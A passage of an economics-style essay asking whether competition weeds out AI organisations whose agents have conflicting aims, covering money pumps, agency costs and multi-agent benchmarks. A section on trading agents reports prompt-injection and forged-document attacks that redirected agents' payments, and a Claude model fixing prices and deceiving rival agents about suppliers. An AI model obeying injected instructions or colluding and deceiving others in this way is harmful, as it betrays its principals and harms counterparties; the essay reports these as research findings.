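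Thornley goes through the theorems that writers on AI have cited. The best known is by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who proved that an agent acts as if it maximised expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms.

- Completeness: the agent ranks any two options or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C.
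- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a chance of A to the same chance of B when the rest of the gamble is the same.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C if the chance of A is high enough, and keep B if that chance is low enough.

The theorem does not involve losses or exploitation. Dutch book arguments do, but they constrain an agent's beliefs rather than its preferences. The complete class theorem concerns dominated strategies, but it assumes completeness and transitivity. Thornley traces the error to a 2007 paper by Omohundro, who overlooked completeness and treated the absence of cycles as transitivity.

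Money pump arguments also rest on assumptions. The money pump for completeness involves an agent that prefers A to a slightly worse version, A−, and has a preferential gap between each of these and B. The agent might swap A for B and then B for A−, and so end up with something worse than it started with. But its preferences don't require it to make both swaps. If it never chooses anything it ranks below an option it has turned down, it will stop at B. Thornley proves that this policy never makes an agent act against its preferences if the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows which trades are coming, and can reason backwards from them.

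The majority in the metals company fails the first of these conditions because its preferences are cyclic. A ledger therefore has to block the majority's choice at some point, as it does when the purchasing and treasury agents vote to take the copper back. Thornley's argument shows that gaps in a group's preferences are harmless under the right policy, but it does not extend to cycles. One reader points out that an agent with cyclic preferences can also refuse whichever trade would complete the pump, though refusing may have some other drawback.

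Many of the replies to Thornley concern the word "theorem". Several readers objected that the cited results clearly concern coherence and that few writers had claimed more for them. Thornley answered that the claim about dominated strategies is false whatever the results are called. Other replies are more substantial. One is that an agent that remembers what it has turned down will increasingly look from the outside as though it has complete preferences. Thornley accepts that this could happen after enough varied choices but says it might take a very long time. Another reader noted that memory uses resources, and that turning down offers does not protect an agent from a predator.

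A reader described to Thornley an agent that prefers A to B and B to C but has a preferential gap between A and C. It might choose C over A, then pay a penny to swap C for B and another to swap B for A. Thornley replied that an agent which foresaw these offers would have chosen A at the start. He then conceded that he had become less sure it is reasonable to assume such foresight when predicting how advanced AI will behave, and that without it the money pump seems to work. This is the most important exchange for trading companies, because a company that trades with strangers rarely knows what they will offer next.

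### From avoiding exploitation to maximising utility

In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) sets out the argument from exploitation as three premises and rejects all of them. He writes about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly human-level cognitive abilities or better, but most of his points apply to an organisation.

According to the first premise, an agent that breaks any of the four axioms is open to a money pump, a series of trades that ends in a guaranteed loss. Bales finds no money pump for violations of continuity. For example, a company might violate continuity by being willing to pay $1 to remove a one-in-ten chance of ruin, and also $1 to remove a one-in-a-billion chance, or any smaller one. This may be unwise, but each payment buys something the company values, so it suffers no guaranteed loss. Bales is less sceptical than Thornley about the money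 pump for completeness. He suspects that it succeeds if the aim is only to model how an AI behaves, and not to establish how it makes decisions.

The second premise is that advanced AI will avoid exploitation, because developers and competition will remove whatever makes a system less capable. Bales replies with an example much like the metals company. Firms face ruthless competition, yet many boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cycles. He infers that either this weakness does little damage in practice or the benefits of majority voting outweigh it. The example is suggestive, but the survival of these boards does not show that majority voting is safe without safeguards, because a board with minutes and a chairman who controls the agenda already has something like a ledger.

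Bales adds that immunity helps only against someone who knows about the weakness, wants to exploit it and has the means to do so. Such a person could often use fraud or superior information instead, and consistent preferences do not protect against either. Perfect consistency across all possible situations may also require more computation than any system can perform, and the effort might be better used to understand the market.

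Competition could favour an exploitable firm if preventing exploitation costs more than the exploitation itself. Suppose the metals company decides by majority vote, meets a circular trader once a year and loses $9,000 before anyone notices. Suppose also that a veto rule would prevent this loss but cost the company one nickel swap a month, worth $5,000 each. Majority voting would then cost $9,000 a year and the veto rule $60,000, so the exploitable company would have the advantage. A cheap ledger might cost less than either, but the company would have to think of using one.

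The third premise is that it would be informative to learn that an AI maximises expected utility. Bales objects that any behaviour can be described this way with a suitable choice of utilities. The company that pays to go from copper to zinc to tin and back might value zinc at ten o'clock, tin at eleven and copper at noon. This objection is weaker against the argument about market selection, which concerns losses of money, because a company that kept paying for these trades would run out of money even if it valued them.

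Bales's argument is compatible with a weaker claim, that pressure for capable systems may push AI to avoid being exploited, mainly in the situations it meets most often and where somebody is likely to take advantage of it.

### Disagreement and exploitable conduct

Suppose four metals companies employ identical agents and differ only in which of the four rules in the table they use. Outsiders who trade in circles can take money from the majority-vote company for as long as it stays in business, but can collect at most a fee or two from each of the others. If the majority-vote company closes, the agents in the other three will still disagree as much as its agents did. Competition would have removed one way of approving trades without changing how far the agents' forecasts differ or whether they share an aim.

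The majority-vote company could also protect itself by adding a ledger, which is probably easier than getting three agents to agree about metals. Pressure from exploiters therefore favours whichever safeguard is easiest to adopt, and that may leave the conflict inside the company untouched. Competition can reduce the conflict itself only if the conflict harms the company even when nobody is exploiting it, for example through duplicated work or time spent arguing.

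## Whether rivals can collect the loss

The outsider who charged the metals company $1,000 a swap had no competition. A second outsider who knew how the company voted could offer the same swaps for $900, and a third for $800. The company would still vote in a circle, but each round would cost it less.

Laibson's lecture slides, *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium* (2018), illustrate the point with apples. Someone who wrongly thinks that eating an apple will save his life might value one at $10 million, but he can still buy it at the ordinary price in a competitive market. If he thinks that only one farmer's apples will save him, and the farmer knows this, the farmer can charge him a fortune.

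### A consumer who changes her mind

In *Safety in Markets*, Laibson and Yariv (2007) prove a general version of this result. In their model of a competitive market, no consumer makes a series of trades that strictly reduces what she started with, even if her preferences change over time and she is wrong about how they will change.

Laibson's example is a woman who has 3 units of consumption for day one, 2 for day two and 1 for day three. On day one she wants to maximise

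ln c₁ + ½(ln c₂ + ln c₃),

where c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the amounts she consumes on each day. The logarithms mean that each extra unit on the same day is worth less to her than the one before. She gives the two later days equal weight and expects to go on doing so. When day two arrives, however, she cares about day three only half as much, and maximises ln c₂ + ½ ln c₃.

| | One monopolist trader | Competing traders |
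|---|---|---|
| Initial endowment | (3, 2, 1) | (3, 2, 1) |
| After the trade on day one | (2.91, 1.46, 1.46) | (3, 1.5, 1.5) |
| After the trade on day two | (2.91, 1.84, 0.92) | (3, 2, 1) |

The monopolist first offers to even out her consumption over the two later days, and she gives up 0.17 units in total for this. On day two she wants to shift consumption back towards the present, and gives up another 0.16 units to do so. Each offer is just good enough for her to accept. She ends with less on every day than she had at the start.

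Competing traders would undercut those offers until she could exchange a unit on one day for a unit on another. She would then give up half a unit of day two for half a unit of day three, and reverse the trade the next day. Her trades would form a circle, as the metals company's did, but she would lose nothing.

*Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* (Selden and Wei, 2015) sets out the theorem's conditions. Consumers must know current and future prices, and those prices must not change from one day to the next. Preferences must also be time-separable, meaning that the value of consumption on one day does not depend on how much the person consumes on another.

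Selden and Wei adapt an example from Laibson and Yariv to show what can happen without separability. On day one, a woman cares only about how much she will consume on day three. On day two, she maximises ln(c₁ + αc₂ + c₃) + c₂, where α is between 0 and 1. Suppose α is ½, consumption costs the same each day, and she consumes nothing on day one. If she reaches day two with 0.9 units to spend, she consumes 0.8 and leaves 0.1 for day three. If she reaches it with only 0.5 units, she leaves all 0.5 for day three. On day one she therefore has a reason to give away 0.4 units, and competition among traders does not stop her.

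Trading must also be free. If each trade cost the woman in Laibson's example 0.05 units, she would pay 0.1 units to make a trade and then undo it. Yariv and Laibson (2004), in an earlier version of *Safety in Markets*, found that when trading has a cost, Dutch books are plausible only for people with wrong beliefs about their own future behaviour. A woman who knew on day one that she would undo the trade on day two would not make it, and so would avoid both fees.

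### Worse off with nothing missing

Competition protects the size of a person's endowment, but she can still use it badly. In Laibson's second example, the woman starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units for the three days and correctly predicts how her preferences will change. In a competitive market she ends with 3, 2 and 1. Nobody has taken anything from her, since the total is still 6 units, but she is worse off by the standards she holds on each of the three days.

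She trades because she does not trust her later self. If she consumed 2.5 units on day one and left 3.5, she would consume about 2.33 on day two and leave only 1.17 for day three. On day one, she would rather consume 3 units immediately than have that happen. If she could not trade, she would keep the original endowment, which she prefers on every day to the result of trading.

The same thing can happen to a company. If the sales agent expects the purchasing agent to spend whatever is left in the budget on unwanted metal, the sales agent may spend the money first, on advertising it would otherwise have postponed. Both agents might prefer a budget that neither could spend this way. The company pays fair prices for everything it buys, so no rival collects the loss.

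A binding contract could prevent this, but Laibson lists several obstacles. The woman would have to foresee the problem, the contract would have to allow for unexpected events, and no third party could be allowed to undo it. Gottlieb and Zhang (2021), in *Long-Term Contracting with Time-Inconsistent Agents*, are more hopeful about people who give too much weight to the present without realising it. They find that the loss from this bias vanishes as contracts with firms become longer, even if the firms have the bargaining power. It does not vanish if the firms are unaware of the bias or cannot offer exclusive contracts. If every agent in a company may sign with its own suppliers, the company cannot easily promise exclusivity, because one agent can undo what another has arranged.

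### From one consumer to several agents

Laibson and Yariv's theorem concerns one consumer at successive times, so it does not apply directly to a company, where several separate agents may act at the same time. The main reason for the result still applies. If every agent trades at the same fixed prices and without fees, each trade exchanges things of equal market value, so no series of trades can reduce the market value of the company's holdings, however much its agents disagree.

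The company lost $20 on the two copper tickets because the outsider quoted each agent a separate price. Suppose instead that many dealers publicly offer to sell such tickets at $56 and buy them at $54. One agent still buys a ticket and the other still sells one, but the company now loses only $2.

Competition among dealers would also reduce the cost of the circular votes. If arranging a swap costs a dealer $50, the fee should fall from $1,000 to about $50. At one round of three swaps a day, the company's $400,000 of slack would then last more than seven years instead of about four months. The dealers would only cover their costs, so nobody would profit from the company's loss.

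The protection fails if the company is large enough to move prices, since its buying would push the price up and its selling would push it down. It also fails if one agent gives money away to restrain another, like the woman in Selden and Wei's example. A treasury agent might overpay a supplier just to keep cash away from the purchasing agent. The protection does not cover ordinary bad luck either. If the price of zinc falls after the company votes to buy it, the company loses money, but so would a united company that had made the same choice.

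Laibson notes that economists use money pumps to dismiss odd preferences in two ways. Some say that people with such preferences would go bankrupt and so play no important part in the economy. Others say that people rarely make trades that impoverish them, so the preferences that lead to such trades must be rare too. Neither conclusion follows if competition protects inconsistent traders. A market full of solvent AI organisations could still contain many whose own choices are inconsistent.

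It may be hard to tell which organisations are internally misaligned. Yariv and Laibson reported in 2004 that, under mild conditions, a model with consistent preferences could explain any pattern of demand. In their 2007 version, however, they argued that inconsistent preferences do produce different market outcomes, and they proposed a test for such preferences.

### When an outsider can keep the profit

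An outsider can still drain money from a divided company if no competitor can make a better offer. The outsider may be the only one who has worked out how the agents vote, may be the only seller of something the company needs, or may deal with each agent privately so that nobody compares prices.

Sellers can keep much of their markup over cost even when they have many competitors. Laibson's slides summarise research on buyers who misjudge the value of each product by a random amount. If the errors follow a bell curve, raising the number of sellers from 10 to 1,000,000 only reduces the markup to about a third of its original level. If the errors are spread evenly over a fixed range, the same increase reduces it to a hundred-thousandth. With bell-curve errors, adding sellers makes it more likely that a buyer will greatly overrate one seller's product, which lets that seller charge more.

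Gabaix and Laibson (2006) showed in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* that hidden charges can survive competition. In their example, a hotel room costs Hilton $100 to provide. Guests who do not think about extras when they book later spend $20 on things like parking and telephone calls, which cost the hotel nothing. Competition drives the advertised price down to $80, at which the hotel breaks even.

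A rival called Transparent could charge $100, offer free extras and warn Hilton's guests about Hilton's charges for extras, but it would gain no customers. A guest who understands the charges can pay Hilton $80 and avoid the extras at an inconvenience worth $10, for a total of $90. No firm profits from teaching customers about the charges, because customers who understand them can avoid them and still get the low room price. Gabaix and Laibson call this the curse of debiasing.

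Evidence from online auctions suggests that buyers overlook such charges. Laibson's slides describe 80 eBay auctions in which sellers received an average of $7.54 when shipping was free and $10.14, including the shipping charge, when shipping cost $3.99. In 76 iPod auctions, an extra dollar of shipping raised the seller's revenue by an estimated $1.13 if the charge appeared only at checkout, but by 66 cents if it appeared at the top of the page.

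A company can make this mistake even if all its agents are competent. Suppose the purchasing agent chooses a warehouse by its advertised rent, the sales agent later orders rush handling without knowing what it costs, and neither sees the whole bill. Suppose three-quarters of the warehouse's customers work this way. The warehouse spends $10,000 a month to serve each customer and advertises a rent of $8,500. These customers each pay another $2,000 a month in handling charges, while the others each spend $1,000 avoiding those charges.

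| | Rent | Handling or cost of avoiding it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company whose agents do not compare bills | $8,500 | $2,000 | $10,500 |
| Company whose agents do | $8,500 | $1,000 | $9,500 |
| Either company at a warehouse with no hidden charges | $10,000 | – | $10,000 |

The warehouse only breaks even. The better-governed company gains because the careless customers' charges subsidise its rent. Rivals can therefore collect the divided company's loss without trading with it or knowing that it is divided. The $1,000 monthly gap persists because the careful company has no reason to move to an honest warehouse, and the honest warehouse has no reason to educate the careless company.

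### Forcing a loss on a rival

A firm can also attack a competitor by cutting prices below cost until the competitor runs out of money. *Predatory pricing*, a set of lecture slides, recounts a long dispute over whether this could ever be worthwhile. McGee argued in 1958 that the victim could borrow enough to survive the price war, and that buying the victim would be more profitable than fighting it. Yamey replied in 1972 that buying one competitor would attract others, and that a price war could make the victim cheaper to buy.

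*A Theory of Predation Based on Agency Problems in Financial Contracting* (Bolton and Scharfstein, 1990) explains why the victim may be unable to borrow. Investors worry that a firm's manager will pursue private aims, and they cannot easily tell whether poor results are the manager's fault. They can discipline the manager by threatening to stop funding the firm if it performs badly, but that threat gives a rival a reason to damage the firm's performance.

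The lecture slides contain a simplified version of the model. The example below applies it to a young metals company with little cash of its own, using invented figures.

1. The company and a richer rival each need $500,000 to trade next year. With diligent management, each has an 80 per cent chance of earning $1,000,000, so its expected revenue is $800,000.
2. The company's investor cannot see whether the manager is diligent. A manager who neglects the business is sure to fail but gets a private benefit worth $400,000. The manager will therefore be diligent only for at least $500,000 of the revenue from success, since an 80 per cent chance of $500,000 is worth $400,000.
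3. This leaves the investor at most $500,000 if the company succeeds, which is worth $400,000 on average. The investor will lend no more than that, so the company must supply $100,000 itself.
4. After a normal year, the company would have $150,000 and could get the loan. After a price war, it would have $50,000 and could not.
5. The price war costs the rival $100,000 this year. If the company closes, the rival will earn $1,400,000 from a successful year instead of $1,000,000. An 80 per cent chance of the extra $400,000 is worth $320,000, so the attack pays.

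The investor could deter the attack by promising to fund the company even after a bad year, because the rival would then spend $100,000 on a price war and gain nothing. A partial promise would also work. If the investor commits to renewing the loan with probability β after poor results, the rival's expected gain falls to (1 − β) × $320,000, which is no more than its $100,000 cost if β is at least about 69 per cent.

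The promise weakens the manager's incentive to work in the first year. Suppose diligence that year guarantees funding for the second, neglect leads to poor results, and a funded second year is worth $400,000 to the manager. Neglect then costs the manager (1 − β) × $400,000, or $125,000 if β is just high enough to deter the rival. If the manager can gain more than $125,000 by neglecting the business in the first year, no value of β both deters the rival and keeps the manager diligent. The best contract in Bolton and Scharfstein's model therefore has to balance these two aims.

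The rival in this model benefits from the conflict between manager and investor because that conflict has made the company's funding fragile. It does not need to find a contradiction in the company's choices. The manager may be diligent and still lose the business, since the investor cannot verify that diligence. In an earlier version of the paper, *Agency Problems, Financial Contracting, and Predation*, everyone knows that the company is worth funding in each period, so the rival does not need to convince anyone that the market is unprofitable.

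Predation can therefore eliminate a well-run organisation and leave a richer one that is no better governed. It may be less dangerous to AI organisations whose owners can inspect their agents' work, because they could tell whether losses came from a price war or from neglect. But an owner who relies on a monthly profit figure would be in the same position as Bolton and Scharfstein's investors.

### What has happened to AI agents that trade

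AI agents have already lost money to the people they traded with. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in business roles, had the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack. The shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to less than $800. Customers persuaded the model to issue discount codes and give some goods away, and it sold metal cubes at a loss. A single agent made these decisions, so a division between agents cannot explain the losses.

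The second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, added a chief executive agent to supervise the shopkeeper. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent and the number of items given away halved. However, the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds and store credits increased. Anthropic suspected that many of the problems came from training the models to be helpful. If so, the two agents failed because they were too similar, and the chief executive had little inclination to use its veto.

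The *Wall Street Journal* tried a version of the shop in its newsroom the same year, and the shop ended up more than $1,000 in debt. One reporter produced forged board minutes suspending the chief executive's power to approve decisions. The agents accepted the document, and the shop gave its goods away. This attack exploited the way the organisation divided authority, but it worked because neither agent could tell that the minutes were false. A single gullible agent might have obeyed a forged order from its owner just as readily.

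Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) tested agents in a larger simulated market, where agents for 100 customers dealt with agents for 300 businesses. Some businesses used fake credentials or hid instructions in their messages to make the customers' agents choose them. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted these attempts, but the strongest hidden instructions led GPT-4o and some smaller models to send all their payments to the manipulative business. The agents also tended to accept the first offer they received instead of comparing businesses, so competition rewarded a fast reply far more than a better product.

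In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench Arena*, each agent runs its own simulated vending machine at the same location and can email and trade with the others. Andon Labs reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had persuaded its competitors to fix prices and had directed them to expensive suppliers while keeping its own suppliers secret. When an agent running on GPT-5.2 ran out of stock, Opus 4.6 sold it chocolate bars at markups of more than 70 per cent. Here one AI business did collect another's losses, profiting from the other's shortage and ignorance of suppliers. Again, each business had only one agent in charge.

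These cases show that agents can be exploited, but they provide little evidence about internal misalignment. To test whether a loss comes from internal misalignment, one could offer the same deals to the whole group and then to each member acting alone. The loss on the copper tickets disappears if either agent does all the trading, so it comes from the division between them. A shopkeeper agent that gives away its stock will do so even when it works alone, so that loss does not come from a division between agents. *Project Vend* came closest to this comparison by adding a second agent, but it also changed the models and their tools, so its results cannot isolate the second agent's effect.

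### Who would exploit an advanced AI?

Most of the agents in these tests ran on models from 2025, and newer ones may be much harder to fool. An outsider who wants to money-pump a highly capable AI organisation has to find a contradiction in its choices that the organisation has not noticed. People are unlikely to do this often, but other AI organisations are better placed to, especially if they can run copies of the same model and test offers on them in private.

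Whether rivals would profit from a weakness depends on how many of them can exploit it. If the model is publicly available, hundreds of organisations could find the same weakness and compete to exploit it, which would push their fees down towards cost. A single organisation that discovered the weakness and kept it secret could keep charging the full amount. The most profitable weaknesses would therefore be those that few others know about, and an organisation's most obvious inconsistencies might cost it very little.

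This protection applies only to trades in which outsiders compete on price. It would not have helped the shopkeeper in *Project Vend*, because customers asking for free goods have no reason to bid against one another, and more of them would have emptied the shop sooner. Competition among outsiders can therefore make inconsistent preferences almost harmless but increase the losses from gullibility, which even a perfectly united organisation can suffer from.

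## What internal conflict costs without an exploiter

A company whose agents work against each other can lose money even if no outsider notices the conflict. In the metals company, the sales agent might book a lorry for an urgent delivery, and the treasury agent might cancel it to save cash. The company then pays the haulier a cancellation fee and still has to deliver the metal. Nobody has exploited the company, but it now needs a higher price than its rivals to break even.

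### Agents with aims of their own

In economics, agency costs are what an owner loses by delegating decisions to someone with different aims. In 1976 Michael Jensen and William Meckling divided these costs into what the owner spends on monitoring, what the delegate spends on proving good faith, and the loss that remains after both.

Suppose the purchasing agent's pursuit of tonnage costs the company $12,000 a month. The treasury agent could check a sample of its orders for $3,000 a month, which would cut the loss to $5,000, or check every order for $9,000, which would cut the loss to $1,000. Sampling has the lowest total cost, at $8,000 a month. A sensible owner would therefore choose it and accept the remaining $5,000 loss, so even a well-managed company can have some internal conflict.

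Different aims do not always cause such losses. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) points out that, in the standard economic model, an owner who knows everything the delegate knows can write a contract that makes the delegate do what the owner wants, whatever its own aims. A delegate with exactly the owner's aims may still do the wrong thing because the two have different information. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, apply the model to groups in which a supervisor agent hands out subtasks. They worry mainly about agents that secretly pursue other goals and use their private information to hide it. Private information alone worries them less, because agents with fully aligned incentives would report truthfully.

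Members also spend effort trying to sway decisions in their favour. The economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, who analysed this in 1988 and 1990, called the resulting losses influence costs. If the metals company's owner divides a monthly budget between purchasing and sales according to their forecasts, both agents have a reason to exaggerate and to attack each other's figures. The company pays for the time this takes, and the owner may divide the money badly. A fixed 50:50 split would end the lobbying, but the owner would no longer learn which agent had the better use for the money. AI agents can write arguments with very little effort, so most of the work may fall on whoever has to check them.

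### Firms that never settle their conflicts

Richard Cyert and James March, in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), described ordinary firms as coalitions whose members keep disagreeing. In their account, a firm avoids having to settle these disagreements by giving each department its own problems, accepting results that are good enough, and attending to its goals one at a time. After a run of customer complaints, the metals company might let the sales agent build up large stocks. Three months later, with the bank balance low, it might let the treasury agent sell them off. Nobody has to decide which goal matters more, but the company pays for two contradictory policies.

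Slack makes this possible. Cyert and March used the word for whatever a coalition's members receive beyond what it takes to keep them in it, such as an unnecessarily large department budget. In good years every department can have most of what it wants, which leaves them less to fight over. In bad years the firm can absorb losses by taking back some of the slack before it has to cut anything essential.

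This suggests that conflict does more harm as money runs out, because the agents can no longer all get what they want. Cyert and March also thought that firms look for improvements mainly when they miss their targets, so a shortage could instead lead the organisation to fix the conflict.

### Measurements on groups of AI agents

Most experiments on groups of language-model agents give every agent the same goal, so they measure the losses from dividing the work when goals don't conflict.

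Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) ran the largest controlled comparison in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and group structure, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and matching the tools, instructions and computing budget. In independent groups, the agents worked separately and a further step joined their answers without comparing them. In centralised groups, an orchestrator agent assigned and checked the work. The table gives the average share of tasks completed.

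| Task | Single agent | Centralised group | Independent group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | about 55% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | about 56% |
| Web research | 31.8% | about 32% | about 21% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | 50.6% | 44.4% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | 17.0% |

Groups in which the agents debated as equals scored somewhat higher than single agents on office tasks (66.4 per cent) and web research (34.7 per cent). Across all the tasks and group structures, groups did 0.3 per cent worse than single agents on average.

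The first and last rows differ because financial analysis is easier to divide among agents than the Minecraft tasks. In financial analysis, one agent could read company filings while another followed the news and a third looked at operations. In the Minecraft tasks, a single agent could look up a recipe, place the materials and craft the object in three turns. A centralised group assigned one agent to look up the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the object. Only the third agent's work was necessary, because the recipe was available instantly and every agent could already see the inventory.

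Groups also took more turns than single agents, which averaged 7.2. Centralised groups averaged 27.7, and hybrid groups, which had both an orchestrator and direct discussion between agents, averaged 44.3. Between 41 and 50 per cent of the work overlapped, although Kim and colleagues define overlap in one place as repeated subtasks and in another as similarity between the agents' outputs. Some of this repetition was useful as a check, with a small benefit that increased with the number of agents.

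Dividing the work among agents created some errors and caught others. Coordination failures, such as misread messages or two agents taking the same task, occurred at a rate of 1.8 per cent in centralised groups, 3.2 per cent in debating groups and 12.4 per cent in hybrid ones. Single agents cannot make these errors, but they left out relevant context 15.8 to 25.2 per cent of the time, compared with 8.3 per cent for centralised groups.

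Kim and colleagues also report that independent groups amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised groups 4.4 times. These figures are estimates of extra work in the agents' records and are a poor guide to how often a group fails. Independent groups failed 63 per cent of tasks and single agents 53 per cent, a ratio of about 1.2.

The paper proposes 45 per cent as the threshold for using a group, because adding agents tends to make things worse when a single agent already succeeds more often than that. This rule fitted 94 per cent of the cases in the software and command-line tests, but the office tasks are an exception, and the statistical support for the rule is weaker than the paper suggests. The threshold depends on an interaction between group size and the single agent's success rate, which is no longer statistically significant when the analysis allows for there being only six sets of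 tasks. The result that remains after this adjustment is that tasks which are easier for one agent are also easier for groups.

Later experiments are no more favourable to groups. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen* (2026) compared a single agent with a team that passed work from a planner to an executor and then to a third agent. With the same number of model calls, the team scored 0.015 higher, a difference well within the range of chance (p = 0.80). Even with two to three times as much computing, the team only tied the single agent, at 0.739 each. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that computing per agent in application development was lowest with about eight agents and rose in larger groups. This finding is about computing use, so it does not establish that eight agents do the best work.

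### Conflicting aims or poor communication?

Many researchers sort such failures with a taxonomy that Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. It groups 14 types of failure into three clusters, which *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists as system design, inter-agent misalignment and gaps in checking the work. The name "inter-agent misalignment" is misleading for the argument about competition, because the cluster includes failures that can occur between agents with identical aims, such as ignoring another agent's input or failing to ask for clarification.

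The case studies in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* show the same thing. The agents had to agree on probabilities for forecasting questions. In one case, criticism from other agents suppressed a correct minority view. In another, later agents gave a confident answer without checking whether earlier ones had found any real evidence. No agent in either group was trying to produce a wrong forecast, and the first group would have done better with more disagreement.

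*The Collaboration Tax* (2026) has the clearest measurement of losses without conflicting aims. It tested 11 models on 32 cooperative tasks in which two agents each held information the other lacked. The "tax" is the performance lost because the information is split, an idea from the economist Jacob Marschak's 1955 work on teams with a common goal. The loss came from how the agents conversed, not from weak reasoning, and changing the prompt at one stage of the conversation recovered part of it. This is evidence against Rauba and colleagues' treatment of differences in information as harmless when aims are aligned, since agents may report truthfully and still leave out what their colleague needs.

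Groups whose members answer to different owners have further problems. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), Cemri and colleagues studied systems with a shared workspace, so their study excludes failures that occur only with separate owners or private information. In one such failure, an agent never discovers what another can do. Even this is a problem of information rather than a conflict of interest, although separate owners make real conflicts of interest more likely.

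There are few measurements of how much money an AI group loses when its members have conflicting aims. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) analyses only discussions that ended in a wrong answer, and notes that one failure may have several interacting causes. A direct test would run the same group on the same task twice, changing only one member's objective. Without such tests, a poor result from an AI group is weak evidence of internal conflict, although it is good evidence that the group will have higher costs. Market selection acts on those costs whatever their cause.

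### Companies staffed by copies

Wei Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, argues that AI could remove most of the costs of internal conflict. Many industries favour large firms, for example because they can spread fixed costs over more sales. But human firms eventually stop growing because the cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number. Dai attributes much of this cost to differences in values, which lead people to hide information and firms to monitor them. If every worker were an artificial general intelligence (AGI) with the chief executive's aims, the workers could get honest information by asking one another, and the firm could grow much larger. Dai takes this to its limit, in which copies of a single AGI control everything.

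In the discussion under Dai's essay, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that some coordination costs have nothing to do with values. When he worked in large companies, his difficulty was that the company's plan was too large and complex to understand easily, not that he wanted something different. Explaining the whole plan to every worker might not be worth the effort, even if they all shared the same aim.

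The two kinds of cost have different effects on a company's size. Suppose each agent earns a company $12,000 a month, and each pair of agents costs it $2,000, of which $1,500 comes from differing aims and $500 from keeping each other informed. With n agents, the company's monthly profit is

$12,000 × n − $2,000 × n(n − 1)/2.

Profit is highest with six or seven agents, at $42,000. If copies with a common aim replace the agents, the cost per pair falls to $500, the most profitable size rises to 24 or 25 agents, and profit at that size is $150,000. The company becomes almost four times as large, as Dai would expect, but the communication costs Shah describes still limit its size.

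Dai answered that a company of aligned workers could avoid most communication by running each division as if it were a separate firm. The chief executive would intervene only on the rare occasions when coordination was worth it, an idea Dai took from the economist Robin Hanson. Shah objected that the divisions would survive or fail together, so the company would not learn which ones would have failed as separate firms. Dai replied that it could keep separate accounts and close a division that lost money. Shah agreed, but said this does not help if the division has become the only supplier of what it makes.

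Market competition acts on the company as a whole, so a badly governed division can last for years inside a profitable company unless management closes it.

Shah came to agree that conflicts of interest do more damage than the other problems. Dai still had some doubt, because Hanson had remarked that agents with perfectly matched values can still coordinate quite poorly. Recent tests of copies support that doubt. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) put teams of a single model into a simulated world. In the hard setting they averaged 6.2 per cent of the possible score, while a human trial reached 22.1 per cent after only 455 of the 10,000 steps. The world was itself difficult, so poor coordination explains only part of the low scores. But some models did better on the coordination part than on the basic tasks, and others did worse, so a model that is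 good at the tasks is not necessarily good at coordinating.

Copies can also have different aims. The purchasing and treasury agents might be copies of one model and still conflict if their instructions give them different goals. Dai's argument requires all the workers to be aligned to the same person, which being copies does not guarantee.

### Does AI favour central direction?

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, ask a related question, whether AI will move decisions from local managers to headquarters. In their model, a party works harder the more it expects to gain from the result, and ownership determines that gain. Coordination by headquarters multiplies the value of a manager's effort by λ. A manager working alone achieves a fraction α of what the same effort would achieve in partnership with headquarters.

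With two managers, central ownership gives each manager an incentive proportional to λ/6 from working with headquarters. Local ownership gives 1/6 from the same source plus α/2 from the manager's option to work alone. The remaining incentives are the same for managers and at least as strong for headquarters under central ownership, so central ownership is better whenever

λ > 1 + 3α.

Headquarters can also only handle so much information. If there are N managers and headquarters can process the affairs of K of them, the condition becomes

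λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

Suppose there are ten branches with α = 0.2, and coordination makes effort 1.5 times as valuable (λ = 1.5). If headquarters can process five branches, λ must exceed 2.49, so the condition fails. If AI lets it process nine, λ must exceed only 1.38, so central ownership is better. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so central ownership may still be better when it fails.

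AI can also turn a manager's local knowledge into records that headquarters can use. If it cannot, local ownership is better in this model, because headquarters could own a branch it doesn't know how to run. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think AI will favour centralisation overall. They cite American retailing, where single-shop firms' share of sales and employment fell from about a half to a third between 1977 and 2007. That happened with much older technology, so it is only indirect evidence about AI. They also expect some decisions to stay local because messages take time, rare situations leave little data, and laws may require local decisions.

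In the model, local ownership helps because managers work harder when they stand to gain. Agents that already shared the company's aim would not need this incentive, so local ownership would help only because processing and communication are limited. This strengthens Dai's argument if the agents do share that aim.

### When a divided organisation can survive

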